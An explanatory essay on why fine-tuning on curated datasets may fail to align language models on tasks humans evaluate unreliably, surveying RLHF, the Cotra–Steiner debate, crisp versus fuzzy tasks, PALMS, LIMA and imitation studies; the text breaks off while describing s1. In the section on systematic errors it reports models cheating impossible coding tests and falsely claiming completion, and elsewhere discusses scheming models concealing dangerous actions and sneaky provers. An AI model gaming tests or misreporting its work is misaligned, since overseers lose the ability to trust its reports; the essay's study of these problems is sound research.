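# Why fine-tuning on curated datasets may not align models on tasks that humans cannot reliably evaluate

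## Background: capable models, fine-tuning and human judgement

A language model is a computer program that continues a given piece of text. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, they train the program on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, they train it further on far less material, which people have written, selected or scored. Fine-tuning turns the program into one that answers questions and carries out instructions.

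The simplest material for fine-tuning is a curated dataset, a fixed set of examples that people wrote, chose or corrected because they judged them good. Developers use such datasets to align a model to a task, which means getting it to apply its capabilities to the task its users intend. This has worked well where people can recognise a good answer. The outcome is much less clear where they can't and their judgement errs in the same direction each time, since the model may then be trained on bad answers that they judged good.

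### What pretraining teaches

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how models of this kind learn. A model consists of layers of connected nodes, and the strength of each connection is called its weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does better. For a language model, a mistake means giving a low probability to the token (a word or a piece of a word) that came next in the text.

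The model learns grammar and facts on its own because they make the next token easier to predict. Storing the fact that Paris is the capital of France in its weights helps it finish a sentence about the French capital, and learning which symptoms tend to occur together helps it continue a forum thread about a rash.

Pretraining rewards accuracy about the world only as far as the training text is accurate. Physicians write web pages about illness, but so do worried parents and people selling supplements, and a model that predicts text well has to continue each page as its author would. It will continue the opening of a clinical guideline with something like a guideline, but it will tend to answer a question written like a forum post with the kind of reply that forum posts get, including the mistakes.

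Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, so a model trained on the first is to that extent misaligned with its users. They add that making the model bigger does not in itself fix this.

### The health-advice example

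In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a gap between what OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could do and what users could get out of it. GPT-3 had been trained on a large amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and it seemed to her "smart enough" to give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. But when someone asked for advice, it played a "strange improv game", continuing the prompt as some random internet user might have. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could draw on could get the best health advice it was able to give, and how they could tell whether the advice was the best it could give.

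GPT-3 is now outdated, but the gap Cotra described remains, and progress has made it more pressing. Leading systems now pass professional licensing exams in medicine and law, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though they still give false information at times and fail at some basic tasks. In 2021 Cotra could claim only that the model might outperform some salient group of people, such as Reddit users or hired crowd workers. As models improve, they surpass the knowledge of more of their potential trainers.

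The example rests on an assumption that Abram Demski pointed out in a comment on her post. GPT-3 may have represented the medical facts and then added the errors of whoever it was imitating, in which case the right training could remove those errors. Or it may have held many things that people say about illness without distinguishing the true ones from the false, and then its trainers would have to supply the truth themselves. Demski guessed that GPT-3 was somewhere between the two.

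Direct evidence on this question came later. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models hold more factual knowledge than their outputs reveal. They first needed a definition of knowledge that they could measure. For a question *q*, they took every pair made of one correct and one plausible but incorrect answer, and counted how often the correct one received the higher score:

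$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here Ω is the set of all such pairs, *S* is a method of scoring answers using the model, and the bracket equals 1 when the correct answer *a* scores higher than the incorrect answer *ã* and 0 otherwise. Two correct phrasings and three wrong answers make six pairs, so a model that ranks five of them correctly has a *K* of 5/6.

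The result then depends on the choice of *S*. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs, such as the probability of producing the answer, or of producing the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score can also use the computations inside the network. For the internal score, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict from the network's internal state whether an answer was correct. If the internal score ranks the answers better than any external score does, the model has what they call hidden knowledge.

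They tested three open models of seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book or whom a given person married, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. The internal score beat the external ones in all three models, by 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

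This is decent evidence that small models can encode facts that ordinary prompting fails to bring out. The size of the effect ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, so the 40% figure can't be assumed to hold for other models. The questions also had short answers that the researchers could look up, while good health advice involves weighing considerations and making recommendations. Gekhman and colleagues trained the classifier on some 2,000 other questions whose answers they already had. If people's answers on a subject were systematically wrong, the same procedure would train the classifier on those wrong answers, and it is an open question what the classifier would then pick out.

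### Two ways to change what comes out

Supervised fine-tuning is the more direct way to close the gap. People write example outputs, called demonstrations, that show the model how to do the task. Training then works much as before, but on these demonstrations, and adjusts the weights to make similar outputs more probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as standard practice and the simplest way to adapt a language model to the tasks its developers want.

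Fine-tuning also needs little data and computation. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 demonstrations as the first stage of making InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that this took around 0.1% of the computation used in pretraining. So little training is unlikely to teach a model medicine from scratch. The model probably had most of the knowledge already, and the demonstrations changed which parts of it the model used. This is why a small set of well-chosen examples looks like an attractive tool.

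The other method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), instead asks people for preference comparisons, in which a person marks which of two or more outputs for the same prompt is better. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, on many such comparisons until it predicts how highly a person would rate a new output. The main model then produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

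Ouyang and colleagues used both methods in sequence. They used a screening test to hire 40 contractors, who wrote the demonstrations and then ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. They used another 31,000 prompts, without human labels, for reinforcement learning. In 85% of comparisons, the contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting 175-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which is the same size. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer had to stick to a supplied text, the rate of made-up information fell from 41% to 21%. The new models still made simple mistakes, such as missing a false premise in an instruction.

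Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations requires people to produce good answers, while RLHF requires them only to recognise the better one. Most people can tell which of two summaries reads better without being able to write the better one, so a model trained on comparisons may come to outperform the people who trained it. But their comparisons still have to be sound. In the InstructGPT work, contractors supplied the demonstrations and rankings, and also evaluated the resulting model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly these contractors and the researchers themselves. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred the new model at about the same rate as those who had, which makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned the quirks of a few individuals but cannot rule out a mistake that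 both groups would make.

All of this has remained relevant since 2022. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation when models are used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

### The dispute about expert data

Charlie Steiner, commenting on Cotra's post, thought her health-advice problem might be too easy. He suggested that people who want expert medical advice from GPT-3 should fine-tune it on a corpus of expert medical advice. In his slightly more sophisticated version, each training example would pair a piece of advice with a score for how good it was, so that the model learned how advice and scores are related. A user would then put a high score in the prompt, and the model would produce the kind of advice that tends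 to come with high scores. This method, called conditioning on the score, needs no reinforcement learning, and even bad examples are useful because they teach the model what low-scoring advice looks like.

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) tested Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that had already had some instruction training. It correctly answered 67.6% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, a record at the time. Yet a panel of clinicians found only 61.9% of its long answers to the public's health questions in line with scientific consensus. The researchers then used a few example answers to apply a light form of tuning, which learns a short run of artificial input to place before each question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The share of answers in line with consensus rose to 92.6%,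 against 92.9% for answers written by clinicians, and the share the panel thought could lead to harm fell from 29.7% to 5.8%.

This result strongly supports Steiner's side because a few examples closed most of a large gap, even though Singhal and colleagues still considered their model inferior to clinicians overall. However, clinicians could tell whether an answer matched the consensus. The experiment did not test cases where the model has a better answer than the consensus and the panel would fail to see that it is better.

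Cotra addressed this case in her reply to Steiner. She had already written in the post that human demonstrations alone would probably fall short, and she now argued that supervised learning would not be enough for tasks where the model could surpass the people training it. She gave the example of an earlier OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, where the model improved on human-written summaries because the researchers trained it on human feedback as well as on imitation. On some tasks, she expected models to be able to do better than people's evaluations as well as their demonstrations. She thought developers would probably need other aids for those tasks, such as breaking a problem into parts that people can judge, or training models to explain their decisions.

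Steiner partly conceded, and thought supervised learning could broadly reproduce the summarising result after all. He hoped that a model trained on scored examples would learn a dimension of "goodness" running from the worst examples to the best. A user could then ask for a point slightly beyond the best one, and the model might extend the pattern correctly. If that works, the quality of the dataset does not limit the quality of the model's output. But much depends on what the dimension measures, because people assign the scores, and a model could fit them by learning either what makes advice good or what makes people rate it highly. The two may be nearly impossible to tell apart within the examples.

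They also disagreed about which subjects are hard. Steiner had said that medical advice poses little philosophical difficulty and that moral advice needs some conceptual progress first. Cotra thought the dividing line, if there is one, is whether the evaluators can tell what is going on, and that they can fail to do so on a medical question as easily as on a moral one. Steiner answered that he was setting quite a low bar for medicine. He wanted the model to give the same substantive advice as a human expert, perhaps with a better explanation, and did not expect it to discover new conditions or treatments. Experts on morality disagree with one another, and he gave the case of crowd workers who mostly oppose abortion and a panel of experts who mostly support a right to it, where it is unclear whose scores the training should reproduce. He added that even a single person has preferences about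 how to resolve conflicts among their own preferences, which has few parallels in medicine.

Steiner and Cotra were partly discussing different targets for medical advice. Steiner's was the advice a good doctor would give, while Cotra's was the best advice the model could give, which may or may not be the same.

The remaining dispute about data is whether a fixed set of good examples can draw out abilities that the examples do not display, and whether a pattern that a model learns from them continues beyond the best example. Experiments can address both questions, at least where someone holds the correct answers and keeps them out of training. The dispute about judgement is over who decides that an example is good. Steiner's proposals take the expert corpus and the scores as given, which is reasonable for the medicine he had in mind. In Cotra's case, the available raters cannot assign the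 scores reliably, and in Steiner's moral case, the experts do not agree on them. Collecting more examples does not settle who is right about those cases, because someone has to judge the new examples too.

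## What makes a task hard for humans to evaluate

A task is hard to evaluate when the people available to judge its outputs consistently err in the same direction. For example, they may prefer a confident answer to the correct one, or approve a design whose flaw lies outside their field. People also call a task hard to evaluate when few can do it well, when checking it takes a long time, or when judges disagree. Those difficulties matter less for a curated dataset, because money or more judges can resolve most of them.

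### Difficulty, cost and noise

Many tasks are hard to do but easy to judge. Wei gives the example of BrowseComp in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Solving its problems often requires browsing hundreds of websites, but checking a proposed answer against the conditions in the question is much quicker. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and some tasks take far longer to check than to attempt. In an extreme case from the theory of computation, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can determine whether any given program will stop.

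In Go, a single move can be much harder to evaluate than the result of a game. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Anyone who knows the rules can see that it has won a game, but even a professional can mistake a very good move for a bad one, because its benefit may become clear only much later. If professionals curated a dataset of good moves, they might well leave out some of the best ones. They could catch many of these errors by having a strong program play on from each candidate move and counting the wins.

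A task can be easier to evaluate than to perform and still be too hard for most people to evaluate. Checking a proof, for example, can be easier than finding it but still beyond almost everyone. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, expects evaluation to be easier than generation, including in alignment research, and Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, bases much of his hope for supervising advanced models on this. His claim compares how hard evaluation and generation are for the same person, which doesn't establish that the person can do either.

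Checking can also be expensive but still reliable. For example, for software tasks that need human graders, *benchmarking real work* puts the cost of grading one attempt at about 5% of the cost of having a person do the task for comparison. Most of the grading effort goes into marginal cases rather than clear failures. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to treating "hard to verify" as a single category, and one reader of the post expected AI to automate the expensive-to-verify tasks much sooner than the other hard-to-verify tasks. Expensive checking does become unreliable when the budget is too small, because an evaluator who needs an hour and gets a minute has to go by impressions.

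Noise is different again. Suppose that each evaluator has a probability *p* of picking the better of two outputs, and that *n* of them (an odd number) judge independently. The probability that the majority picks the better output is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

An evaluator who judges correctly with probability *p* = 0.6 is wrong four times in ten, but a majority of 101 such evaluators, judging independently, is right about 98% of the time. If *p* = 0.4, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. The panel is then wrong more often than a single evaluator would be, and the consistency of its verdicts across many questions may look like quality.

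High average accuracy can hide this problem. An evaluator who is right on 80% of questions overall may be right 95% of the time on four fifths of them and only 20% of the time on the rest. A large panel of such evaluators would be almost always right on most questions and almost always wrong on the remaining fifth. So a task that people judge well overall can contain a part that is hard to evaluate, and measuring how often evaluators agree won't reveal it.

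### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Much of the recent discussion uses Leike's (2024) distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a crisp task as one with clear criteria, so that people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Examples include proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria. What makes an output good is harder to specify, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Tasks lie on a spectrum between the two.

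Recognising a bus in a picture is a fuzzy task by this definition. Nobody has written down a definition of a bus that includes every bus and excludes every tram and lorry, yet people who look at the picture are nearly always right, so a dataset of their labels will be fine. Bowkis and colleagues therefore add a condition, and define hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

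Other definitions combine the two conditions. In a textbook on AI safety, CeSIA, a French research centre, says that developers cannot generate precise training signals for fuzzy tasks because correct responses are subjective and vary. This seems too pessimistic, because an imprecise signal can still train a model towards better responses. Models write well even though writing is a fuzzy task, which Bowkis and colleagues attribute to the reliable feedback that people can give on writing.

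A crisp task can also be hard to evaluate if the people judging it cannot apply its criteria. For example, a proof is either valid or invalid, but a subtly invalid one may convince readers who lack the specialist knowledge to find the gap. Bowkis and colleagues leave such cases out of their definition because they study research that calls for judgement. But evaluators' errors harm a curated dataset in the same way whether or not clear criteria exist, so a broader category that includes these crisp tasks is more useful here.

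| | Evaluators usually judge correctly | Evaluators err systematically |
|---|---|---|
| **Crisp task** | A sum, with a calculator at hand | A subtly invalid proof, read by non-specialists |
| **Fuzzy task** | Recognising a bus in a picture | Deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety |

The table's rows are not sharply separated. Bowkis and colleagues point out that work that seems crisp is full of judgement calls. In automated red teaming, where one AI system probes another for bad behaviour, an evaluator can easily check whether the code runs. But a person or an AI system still has to decide which behaviours to look for, how realistic to make a scenario, and what a strange response means. These decisions are harder to evaluate, and checking that the code runs does not test them.

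### Different evaluators, time limits and tools

How hard a task is to evaluate always depends on who evaluates it. Bowkis and colleagues call a hard-to-supervise task "relative" if an expert in the field can judge it easily but a non-expert cannot. For instance, clinicians could judge the medical answers in the study by Singhal and colleagues, but many of the patients who ask such questions could not. If clinicians and patients each curated a dataset from the same outputs, the two datasets could therefore differ a good deal in quality.

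Lack of time, like lack of training, can make a task hard to evaluate. Leike describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues at OpenAI trained models to solve grade-school mathematics problems and then asked people whether the solutions were right. When they trained the solver only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its solutions as training went on, and may also have become slower. The problems were so easy that the researchers had to limit people to 45 seconds to see any effect.

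Another arrangement used three models. An "honest prover" had to solve each problem correctly and get a small verifier model to accept the solution, a "sneaky prover" had to get it to accept a wrong solution, and the verifier had to tell the two apart. Over successive rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions, but the honest prover ended up performing well below what the researchers thought it could do.

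Training can make a model better at a task while unintentionally making its outputs harder for people to judge. The evidence comes from people judging easy arithmetic under time pressure, so it doesn't show that the same thing happens when experts take their time. It does suggest that an output's style, as well as its subject, can make evaluation hard.

How hard a task is to evaluate can depend on the tools available. In another of the experiments Leike describes, people had to tell working code from faulty code by reading it, without the usual checks of running it or writing tests. Their accuracy was higher on average with help from a model trained to point out bugs, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

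Experts can also share an error. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium in which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it, and physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have marked many correct statements about light as wrong. This one example doesn't establish how often experts share an error, but it shows that consulting more of them may not reveal it. Experiments helped expose the aether error, but Bowkis and colleagues add that fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, correct their errors less well.

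### Where systematic errors come from

Lack of expertise is the most obvious reason a task is hard to evaluate, but experts can also lack information. Someone who has not read a novel can tell whether a summary of it is clear and plausible, but not whether it is accurate, so they will tend to prefer a fluent summary with an invented subplot to a clumsy but faithful one. Reading the novel would let them check the summary's accuracy, which makes the task merely expensive to evaluate if someone is willing to pay for the reading.

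People may fail to evaluate a text reliably even when they have full access to it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collect evidence of this, including work by William Saunders and colleagues in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries although they could consult the source. Casper, Davies and colleagues attributed some failures to limited time, attention or care, and others to incomplete information, and thought developers could reduce these within RLHF. They classed two other problems as fundamental, requiring methods other than RLHF: people cannot judge performance on difficult tasks well, and outputs can mislead them. The models in those studies were much weaker than current ones, so the error rates are of historical interest, but the classification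 has held up.

Medical advice is also hard to evaluate because its effects may take months to appear, and a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway. An evaluator who has to grade the advice today goes by how reasonable it seems. For some tasks, a curator could wait and use the outcomes as labels. Six months after someone writes a strategy memo, for example, its predictions have mostly come true or failed. Waiting doesn't help when a bad outcome would itself be a disaster. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" and suggests that the lack of safe feedback from outcomes may be part of what people mean when they call a task fuzzy.

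A task can also be hard to evaluate because it is long. Leike gives the example of judging whether a human came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. Each action may be easy to understand, and a patient evaluator could read them all, but in practice people skim and rely on the agent's own account of what it did. They will tend to miss a harm that appears only as a small detail, and these errors will all favour approval.

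This definition is hard to apply to moral advice, because evaluators can be systematically wrong only if there is a correct answer. Steiner argued in his exchange with Cotra that people may give conflicting moral judgements without any of them being mistaken. Without a standard of correctness, a dataset of moral advice only records the opinions of the people the curator chose. Calling moral advice hard to evaluate therefore requires choosing a standard, such as what the person asking would endorse after learning the relevant facts and thinking for a long time. A curator's snap judgements may well be biased relative to that standard.

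People also disagree about standards when nothing moral is at stake. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) examined how researchers measure whether models follow complex instructions. It found that results depended on the instruction's phrasing, and that different benchmarks used inconsistent metrics that could not be compared. Two teams could each curate examples of instruction-following that they consider excellent and teach a model somewhat different things.

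John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, described a case in which the evaluators never ask the question that matters. Someone asks a future language model for a cheap fusion generator they can build in a garage. The design works as promised, and they publish it without thinking to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. Their criteria were clear, since anyone can measure power output and cost. The model hid nothing and would have answered the question. The design still fails by their own standards, because they would not have wanted to publish plans for a bomb.

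Wentworth has compared this to a contract drawn up by a business owner who doesn't know which clauses matter and a lawyer who doesn't know what the business needs. He expects the result to be worse than what an owner with legal training would write, even if the owner and the lawyer both mean well. The comparison is plausible, though people often sign workable contracts, partly because a good lawyer knows which questions to ask on the client's behalf. Whether a model would ask such questions depends on its training, and a curator who doesn't know the questions is unlikely to notice that they are missing from the example answers.

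Finally, training or circumstances may push an output towards looking good, which makes its appearance weaker evidence of its quality. Bowkis and colleagues cite results from developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues note that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The concern is with harder tasks, where training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest.

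### AI-written mathematics

Mathematics shows these differences well, because AI systems now produce research-level results and people can check them in two very different ways. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician imagines getting a letter from a stranger with a supposed proof. She would have to spend hours on every line to tell whether the conclusion was true. If the stranger had written the proof in a suitable computer language, a program called a proof assistant could check the logic for her.

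OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a case without such a program. The company ran an internal model on ten research-level problems set by leading specialists, and acknowledged that it was hard to tell without expert review whether the resulting proofs were correct. At least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the specialists solved them, so few people were well placed to judge the attempts.

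In August 2026 OpenAI released ten more results, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It said each one resolved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that this time OpenAI supplied formal versions for the proof assistant Lean. He also noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem but did not say how many problems it had tried without success.

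Over the following days experts read the nearly 250-page paper, and many grew frustrated. According to Scientific American, they said that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without citing them properly, which contradicted OpenAI's statement that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Lean could not have helped with this, since it only checks whether a proof follows from its assumptions. A human reader still has to check the literature to see whether the result is new, judge whether it is important, and confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem mathematicians care about.

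Suppose a company published several hundred manuscripts by one model, and only some came with Lean proofs. Someone assembling a dataset of valid proofs could include the machine-checked ones without understanding them, provided the formal statements are right. Specialists would need hours or days to check each of the others, and might still miss a gap in an argument that reads well. The subject and author would be the same throughout, but without a Lean proof, a crisp task that anyone can evaluate becomes one that most mathematicians can't.

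### Judging whether a new model is safe

Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about the judgement that a new AI system is safe to deploy. They discuss plans in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research and people rely on the results to decide whether to deploy the next system. That decision rests on an estimate of the probability that the system is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

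Judging whether an AI system is safe involves nearly every source of difficulty. The relevant information may be hidden, because a system that behaves well in tests may be safe or may only be good at concealing dangerous actions. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who long denied doping. Nobody can safely find out which is true by deploying the system and watching it, so researchers use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how much these reveal about the system itself.

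Evaluators also have to combine the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some reason to think the next system is not scheming. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but if they all share a false assumption about how such systems work, they may all fail for the same reason. Each paper can be correct up to its stated uncertainty while the overall verdict is badly overconfident, so an evaluator who checks the papers one by one would miss the problem.

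In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) is more hopeful about the research that leads up to such judgements. He expects people to be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does, since alignment research is their own field. He also thinks decisions requiring research taste take up only a small part of researchers' time, and that researchers can make up for poor taste by letting models try many things and replicating the most interesting findings. Yet he reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although it devoted much of its 2025 supervision research to them. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for did not benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had nothing to improve.

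Leike's argument is strongest for work whose results people can measure or repeat. It is weaker for the step from those results to a conclusion about safety, because people can understand a paper and still misjudge what it implies, as physicists who believed in the aether did. Replication would not catch a shared false assumption, since every repetition would rely on it. Nobody knows how often alignment researchers make such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying completed research projects whose answers are already known, but neither they nor Leike give a measured error rate.

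## What curated datasets have achieved, and the conditions they relied on

Several research teams have substantially changed a model's behaviour with a thousand examples or fewer. They worked on tasks where someone could tell whether the examples were good and whether training had improved the model. Their work shows what a curated dataset needs to succeed, and therefore what can fail on a task that people evaluate badly.

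### Eighty examples on sensitive topics

In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison at OpenAI set out to change how GPT-3 answered questions about subjects such as abuse, illness and terrorism. Their method, described in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, starts from a written statement of how the model should behave. They chose eight categories of sensitive topic and wrote a short position for each. On human characteristics, for instance, the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. They based the positions largely on US and international human rights law and did not claim that the positions suited every culture.

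Next they wrote questions and hired a professional writer to answer them in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy covered subjects like history, science and government policy (for example, why San Francisco doesn't build more housing). After about 60 examples in small trials, the largest GPT-3 model had mostly learned to answer the question and to match the examples' punctuation and length, so 70 seemed enough to start with. The other ten were on categories where the model had done badly, and for these the writer worked from an outline of what the answer should contain.

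They fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on two passes through the dataset. To measure the effect of good writing alone, they also fine-tuned the same models on 100 well-written passages from books and Wikipedia that took no particular position on the sensitive topics.

To test the models, the researchers wrote five new questions per category and drew three answers to each, which made 120 answers per model. They used three measures:

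- Software called Perspective API estimated the probability that a reader would find an answer toxic.
- Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it.
- The researchers gave each model openings such as "she was very" and recorded the descriptive word that it most often used for people of a given gender, religion or race.

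After an earlier round of evaluation they had gone back and improved the dataset where the model fell short. They completed this loop once.

The fine-tuned models had lower toxicity scores than the original ones, and the gap was widest at 175 billion parameters, where the original model was most toxic. The control models scored in between. Human raters also scored the fine-tuned models higher, by a margin that grew with model size. The average ratings for the largest model were as follows.

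| Category | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Political opinion and destabilisation | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The average score across the eight categories rose from 2.88 to 3.92. Results on the word test were more mixed. The largest model's most common word for Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", which replaced one bias with another, and a smaller fine-tuned model still produced "Terrorism". Fine-tuning reduced the largest model's general ability only slightly. Its scores changed by no more than one percentage point on 12 of 18 tests of arithmetic, language and trivia, and by no more than three on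 the others.

This is an impressive result from only 80 examples, and OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) reports that it surprised the company. The same announcement left open how well the method would work on real users' prompts, since all the training and rating had used a question-and-answer format.

Health received the highest rating after fine-tuning, but PALMS avoided Cotra's health-advice problem rather than solving it, because its written position on health ruled out diagnosing conditions or recommending treatment. When asked how to treat cancer, the original GPT-3 recommended eating lots of meat and fat and warned that oncologists learn nothing useful about nutrition. The fine-tuned model told the user to see a doctor and mentioned surgery, chemotherapy and radiation. Anyone can see that the second answer is much better, but Solaiman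 and Dennison worried that even naming the possible treatments might count as giving advice. They were measuring whether the model kept to the position, so a model that gave excellent medical advice would have scored worse.

### A thousand examples of a helpful assistant

Two years later, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a broader claim, the "superficial alignment hypothesis". It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use when talking to people. If that is right, a small dataset should be enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant.

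"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 prompts paired with responses. The researchers took 750 of these pairs from online communities, mainly the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the how-to site wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, while the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. The researchers used no reinforcement learning or preference comparisons.

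Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other systems. They judged the LIMA model's answer equal or preferable to the answer from GPT-4 in 43% of cases, from Google's Bard in 58%, and from DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. The researchers also read 50 of the answers and judged that 44 did what the prompt asked, including 25 that were excellent.

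Further experiments used a smaller model, with ChatGPT grading the results. Filtering the training answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, and more varied prompts helped too. Multiplying the amount of data by up to 16 made no difference. For a general-purpose assistant, then, a curator's effort seems better put into choosing examples than into collecting more of them.

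*MetaAI*, a critical post about the paper, splits the 43% into 18% of cases where the raters preferred the LIMA model's answer and 25% where they found neither answer significantly better. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57%. GPT-4 was the best model available at the time, so this was a good result for fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, but the LIMA model was still some way behind.

The post's more important objection is that preferences are a poor measure of what users need, such as code that meets its specification or the knowledge to pass a medical exam. LIMA reported no standard accuracy tests. One commenter on the post defended human evaluation because many benchmarks contain errors and models may have seen the questions in training. Another pointed out that the general-knowledge tests the post wanted measure capabilities, which alignment training was unlikely to change. Both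 points are fair, but neither shows that crowd workers notice when a well-written answer is false.

### Imitation that pleased the raters

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), from the same month, measured both human preferences and accuracy for open models of up to 13 billion parameters trained to imitate ChatGPT. The main training dataset came from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and from existing collections of its answers. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation model's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated around 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal or better.

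The imitation models looked promising until they were tested on questions with known answers. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before the imitation training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The smaller model's score fell from 17 to 10. Training on more conversations did not improve scores on this test or on tests of coding and general academic knowledge.

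The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did too in 13% of cases before training and in 81% after training on the most data. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one case, the imitation model explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, much as ChatGPT had, but the explanation was entirely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that raters without expertise or much time can miss such errors and tend to choose answers that sound confident. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

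So the raters' errors were systematic, although an expert or a reference book would have exposed the models' mistakes.

The experiment doesn't show that the LIMA model was inaccurate, because that model was five times larger and was trained on examples written by people. The two papers also largely agree about where a model's knowledge comes from. Gudibande and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a lightweight way to draw out knowledge a model already has, which would explain why copying a more knowledgeable model's style added no knowledge. But their results suggest that a high rating proves less than the LIMA paper implies.

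Imitating ChatGPT on a narrower task worked better. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers, which ChatGPT had generated in the style of Natural Questions, raised its score from 20 to 27.

### Worked solutions to hard mathematics

Two papers from early 2025 found that small datasets can also work for mathematics, even though solving a competition problem is harder than writing a pleasant answer. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly mathematical, and had Google's Gemini model write out its reasoning and a solution for each. They removed faulty entries and any question that either of two existing models could answer. They then selected 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those on which Gemini had reasoned at length. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter open model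 on these took 26 minutes.

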